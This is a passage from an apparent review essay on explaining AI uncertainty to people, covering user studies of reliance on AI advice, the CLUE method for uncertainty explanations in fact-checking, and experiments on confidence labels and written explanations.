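Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without advice. They also did better than the forest, by about one correct answer in 40. Telling people the overall accuracy helped little, presumably because it doesn't help them tell which advice to reject.

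The figure for similar people came from a second model, a decision tree that the researchers trained to predict where the forest makes mistakes. Each leaf groups people with similar features, and participants saw the share of that group for which the forest had been right, such as 82.5%. The tree's rules describe who is in each group and could have explained why the advice was doubtful, but the researchers left them out because they thought the rules would overwhelm people. Neither this figure nor the forest's confidence separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, since the forest may do badly on a group because it has few examples or because incomes in that group vary a lot.

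Participants used the reliability information much as intended. The forest was wrong in eight cases, which the researchers had arranged so that four showed a low reliability figure and four a misleadingly high one. Compared with people who saw only the advice, both groups with case-by-case information were less likely to follow the mistakes with a low figure and more likely to follow those with a high figure. Their reliance was therefore only as well calibrated as the figures they saw. This makes errors in the uncertainty estimate more harmful, because people who treat a low figure as a warning will also treat a high figure as a reason to trust the advice.

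*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later and more optimistic account of the same experiment for medical readers, describes accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. In the original results, people shown this accuracy followed the AI's confident mistakes slightly less often than people shown the model's confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant. People shown accuracy on similar cases also followed these mistakes more often than people given no reliability information. The evidence supports giving people some measure of reliability for each case, but it doesn't favour either measure.

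The income task also made learning unusually easy, because participants practised on ten cases and found out after every decision whether they had been right. They could learn within minutes how much a low figure meant. An underwriter would wait months or years to find out whether an approved applicant repays, and would never find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Behzad and colleagues found no difference between the groups in how well people thought they understood the AI, which suggests that participants learned when to trust it without learning how it worked.

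## Explaining a language model's doubt in words

Many people misread attribution charts, so a sentence might convey uncertainty better. The lender's system could write, "The two models disagree about this applicant because few past applicants had been in a job for ten years." An underwriter could understand that without learning to read error bars. Large language models write such sentences fluently, but the reason a sentence gives may have little to do with what made the model uncertain.

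### What counts as the prediction

Sarpong and Commey's definition of an attribution requires one number to explain, a fixed list of features and a reference. The loan model has all three, but a text generator has no obvious equivalent for any of them.

A 100-word answer takes more than 100 token predictions, each with its own probabilities. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, point out that one medical answer can combine confident general facts with an uncertain detail about listeria. Adding up the uncertainty of every token doesn't give a good total, because the sum includes uncertainty about wording, such as whether to write "begins" or "starts". Another method is to generate several answers and measure how far their meanings agree, but that requires a way to judge which sentences mean the same thing.

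The choice of features is just as unclear. The token "D" in "vitamin D" means little alone, while a whole sentence may contain only one relevant phrase. If two passages contradict each other, together they cause uncertainty that neither would cause alone. There is also no average sentence to use as a reference. Sarpong and Commey mention a paraphrase as one option, but it keeps the content whose effect one usually wants to measure.

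### From conflicting passages to an explanation

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, avoid the problem of long answers by choosing a task with a one-word verdict. A language model reads a claim and two passages of evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. Their method, CLUE (unrelated to the counterfactual method of the same name), measures the model's uncertainty as the entropy of the three verdicts' probabilities. For probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the entropy is 1.37 bits, out of a possible 1.58. The calculation requires access to the model's internal scores but involves running the model only once.

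The method's features are pairs of short text spans, with one from the claim and one from a passage, or one from each passage. To find them, the method picks the attention head in the final layer that matters most to the verdict. An attention head is a part of the network that controls how much each token draws on the others. The method groups tokens that attend strongly to each other across the two texts, and neighbouring tokens in a group form a span. GPT-4o then labels each pair of spans as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. Finally, the method prompts the original model with the three highest-scoring pairs to give its verdict and explain how these pairs affect its certainty.

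A second version also steers the model's attention as it writes. In 100 attention heads, it multiplies the attention to tokens outside the chosen spans by 0.01 and rescales the rest. Sun and colleagues chose these heads by switching off each head in turn and measuring how much the entropy changed.

However, the prompt doesn't include the entropy, and the method selects spans for their influence on the verdict, not on the uncertainty. A span can strongly influence the verdict by making the model more certain. The procedure therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanation identifies the true source of the entropy, so this needs testing.

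### Do the explanations follow the entropy?

Sun and colleagues tested this on 600 health claims and 600 claims from a more varied fact-checking dataset. They made 12 altered versions of each case by inserting a random adjective or adverb, then recorded how much the entropy changed and whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. Faithful explanations should mention a word more often when it changed the entropy more.

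Averaged over three models and both datasets, the correlation between the two was −0.09 for an ordinary prompt, 0.03 when the prompt included the spans, and 0.06 when steering was added to that prompt. With steering, all six correlations were positive and four were statistically significant. The improvement is consistent, but a correlation of 0.06 accounts for less than half a percent of the variance. The significance is probably overstated because the test treats the 12 versions of each claim as independent.

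A random adjective is also a poor substitute for a conflict between sources. A more direct test would be to delete one of the conflicting spans named in the explanation and check whether the entropy falls.

The choice of model mattered more than the method. On the health claims, the ordinary prompt scored 0.12 with a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, while the full method scored only 0.02 to 0.03 with the other three models. The full method still helped the DeepSeek model, raising its score to 0.18.

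Some of the errors come from the spans. Sun and colleagues checked 150 pairs by hand and found that 35 contained a fragment or a vague phrase, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D". GPT-4o gave 21 pairs the wrong label, and 13 of those pairs appeared in the final explanations.

The human ratings favour the method less clearly than the paper suggests. Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from the ordinary prompt and one from each of the method's two versions. An explanation from the method came first for overall quality 68% of the time. The paper presents this as a clear preference, but a random ranking would have given 67%, because the method supplied two of the three explanations. The figures for helpfulness (73%) and lack of redundancy (76%) are a little above chance. Agreement between raters was also mostly low.

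### Conflict is not ignorance

The entropy of a single model's verdict is its total predictive uncertainty and can't be split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Suppose two systems, each an ensemble of two language models, give average probabilities of 0.45 for "supports", 0.45 for "refutes" and 0.10 for "neutral". The first system judges a claim on which two good medical trials disagree, and both its members give exactly those probabilities. The second judges a claim about an obscure chemical, and one member gives 0.85 for "supports" and 0.05 for "refutes", while the other gives the reverse. The total entropy is 1.37 bits for both systems, but the epistemic part is 0 for the trials and 0.62 bits for the chemical.

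A reader should respond differently to the two cases. For the trials, the reader can compare their quality or look for a third. More training on similar claims wouldn't settle the disagreement, so the uncertainty is aleatoric given the evidence supplied. For the chemical, the passages may be clear to a chemist, so the reader should ask one or use a better model.

Sun and colleagues' method would explain both cases by spans that agree or disagree. They acknowledge that it doesn't cover uncertainty from insufficient evidence or from gaps in the model's knowledge. Because the prompt requires an explanation based on three span pairs, whatever the cause of the uncertainty, a model that lacks knowledge may produce a plausible account of conflicting evidence. A reader might then spend time resolving a conflict that had little to do with the model's uncertainty.

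### An experiment with 208 people

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help people decide when to rely on an AI fact-checker. They recruited 208 people online, and each judged eight real claims. For each claim, participants saw the AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two passages of evidence they could click to open.

One group also saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, produced with Sun and colleagues' method. Another saw an explanation of the verdict, and the control group saw only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the certainty. The researchers edited the explanations by hand where necessary, so the experiment tested somewhat better explanations than the method produces alone. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and half had a certainty below 50%.

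In a pilot, participants had to say whether each claim was true, and they mostly read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore gave participants five minutes to choose instead between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

| Measure | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was correct | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
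| Used it when it was incorrect | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Used it when certainty was high | 57.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Used it when certainty was low | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% |
| Participants who opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Helpfulness of explanations (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on reliance. People who saw uncertainty explanations used the AI's verdicts slightly less often, whether the verdicts were right or wrong, although Warren and colleagues had expected these explanations to help people judge the AI. Participants didn't give verdicts of their own, so the experiment has no separate measure of accuracy. If using a correct verdict and declining an incorrect one both count as good decisions, the three groups made good decisions 69.6%, 68.3% and 68.7% of the time.

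Uncertainty explanations were unlikely to improve decisions in this experiment because its design varied the AI's certainty independently of its correctness. An uncertain verdict was no more likely to be wrong than a certain one, so even someone who understood the AI's uncertainty perfectly would have gained nothing by acting on it. The experiment is better evidence about how people use these explanations than about how much the explanations could help with a well-calibrated system.

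The certainty percentage may also have confused people. For the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as its construction used, the AI's verdict was "false" with 31% certainty. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, and the 31% can't be the probability of the verdict, because the most likely of three options always has a probability of at least 33%. But a participant could easily have thought the AI had rated the claim as probably true.

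The uncertainty explanation for this claim was hard to follow as well. One passage contained a sentence denying that a professor had said a windmill will "never generate" the energy invested in it. The explanation first cited this sentence as contradicting the claim, then a fragment of the same sentence as agreeing with it. The verdict explanation was much clearer: someone had misrepresented a quotation, and a windmill on a good site could generate the energy invested in it in three years or less. Participants had mixed opinions of the uncertainty explanations, and one called the AI "very contradictory and confused" on some claims.

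An explanation that exposes that confusion could still be useful. If a model's uncertainty really came from misreading a denial, exposing the misreading would show that the evidence doesn't conflict. One participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations. But to spot such errors, a reader has to check the explanation against the evidence.

### The value of the evidence

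Participants said they used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. They used the explanation in 51.8%, the verdict in 41.1% and the certainty in 31.0%. Only three of the 208 participants never opened any evidence. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to outside sources at most 28% of the time. The short passages in this experiment were one click away, which probably explains much of the difference.

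Both kinds of explanation led people to open less of the evidence. The groups' decisions were about equally good, so this wasn't necessarily harmful. Explanations that summarise the evidence correctly may save readers some work. Reading less of the evidence would be riskier with long documents, where a misleading quotation is harder to notice.

People also trusted some evidence for poor reasons. The researchers had removed source names, so participants looked for other signs of reliability. Some gave more weight to a passage because it contained statistics.

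People in this experiment found uncertainty explanations and verdict explanations equally helpful, and both more helpful than a verdict and a number alone. Sun and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that uncertainty explanations help, but the benefit may have come from having some explanation of the evidence.

### Uncertainty by word, by step or for the whole answer

The entropy of a single verdict can't show which parts of a long answer are uncertain, so Villavicencio and colleagues tested three ways to show this. They gave 192 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Everyone saw the same answers and could follow links or search the web before deciding.

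One group saw a single uncertainty score that the model had reported for each answer. A second group saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own self-reported score. A third group saw words highlighted in red, with darker red for words to which the model had assigned lower probability. The remaining group saw no information about uncertainty.

| Measure | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Each argument | Each word |
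|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Followed a link | 55.7% | No significant change | 31.8% | No significant change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | No significant change | 24.7% | No significant change |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more, and the increase did not depend significantly on whether the AI was right. Perhaps the many unmarked words reassured them. Some participants used the red words as a guide to what needed checking, while others found them distracting.

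The diagram is the closest of the three to an explanation of uncertainty, because it shows which argument is doubtful. It made people less confident in their answers, yet they checked fewer outside sources. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants treated the diagram as a form of checking. The size of the drop is unclear, because the paper estimates that people followed a link in 12% of trials with correct answers and 20% of trials with incorrect ones, which doesn't fit an overall rate of 31.8%. But a drop is consistent with Warren and colleagues' finding that explanations led people to open less evidence.

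The three displays differed in more than their level of detail. The scores for words came from token probabilities, while the other scores came from the model's own reports, and only one display rearranged the answer into a diagram. The researchers reasonably defend these differences as reflecting current practice, but the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effects of the layout and the source of the scores. They also left the scores uncalibrated, so paying more attention to them might not have improved anyone's answers.

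### What people think "confidence" means

A shorter message, such as "low confidence", avoids these complications but leaves readers to guess what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about such messages. Some took a confidence percentage to be the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during the interview. None of these concerns how much the model had learned about the subject.

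The researchers then showed each of 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer, either correct or incorrect, about houseplant care, a physics calculation or a drug dose. Some participants saw no indicator, while others saw a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or sources with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

Among people who saw some form of confidence, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers also received average ratings of 3.77 and 3.62. The confidence level, which the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the answer was correct, therefore affected ratings as much as correctness did, though both effects were small.

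The type of indicator no longer affected trust once participants learned whether the answer was correct, which is unsurprising because they no longer needed an indicator. However, trust fell more after the reveal among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points on average) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41). The experiment measured only ratings of a single answer, so it can't show whether the indicators would help people decide which answers to follow.

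Interviewees also wanted to know where a confidence score came from, and one suggested highlighting the parts of an answer that needed checking. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, highlighted words increased agreement with wrong answers as well as right ones, which is a reason to test the idea before adopting it.

### Explanations against bare probabilities

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared written explanations with plain probabilities. The explanations justified the AI's answer but did not describe its uncertainty. In one experiment, participants solved ten visual puzzles with advice that was wrong on four of them. The researchers counted an error as corrected if the participant rejected the wrong advice and found the right answer.

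People who saw a written explanation corrected the AI's errors in 13 of 80 opportunities (16.2%), while people who saw the AI's probability for each option did so in 30 of 80 (37.5%). Each group had 20 people. The paper's first version treated the differences in error correction as significant, but it reported the same test statistic for them as for overall accuracy, which suggests a mistake. In the August 2026 revision, the difference is not statistically significant.

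In this comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations and a specialised puzzle-solving network supplied the probabilities. The researchers also chose the puzzles separately for each system. Some of the gap may therefore reflect which errors were easier to notice.

The order reversed when Cohen and colleagues used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People corrected 47.5% of errors and answered 72.5% of questions correctly with written explanations, compared with 35.0% and 47.0% with probabilities. An argument in words is easier to check against a question in words than against a pattern of shapes. The probabilities were also less informative on these questions, because they were the language model's own estimates and were often very high for wrong answers. On the puzzles, the network's probabilities were often spread over several options, which could help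 a doubtful participant find an alternative.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the answers would have been if the system had used the probabilities to choose between the network's answer and the participant's. Their rule accepted the network's answer to a puzzle when the probabilities of its top two options differed by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule doesn't depend on anyone interpreting the probabilities correctly. It still needs to be tested with new participants, because the calculation reuses the answers of the 20 people who saw probabilities.
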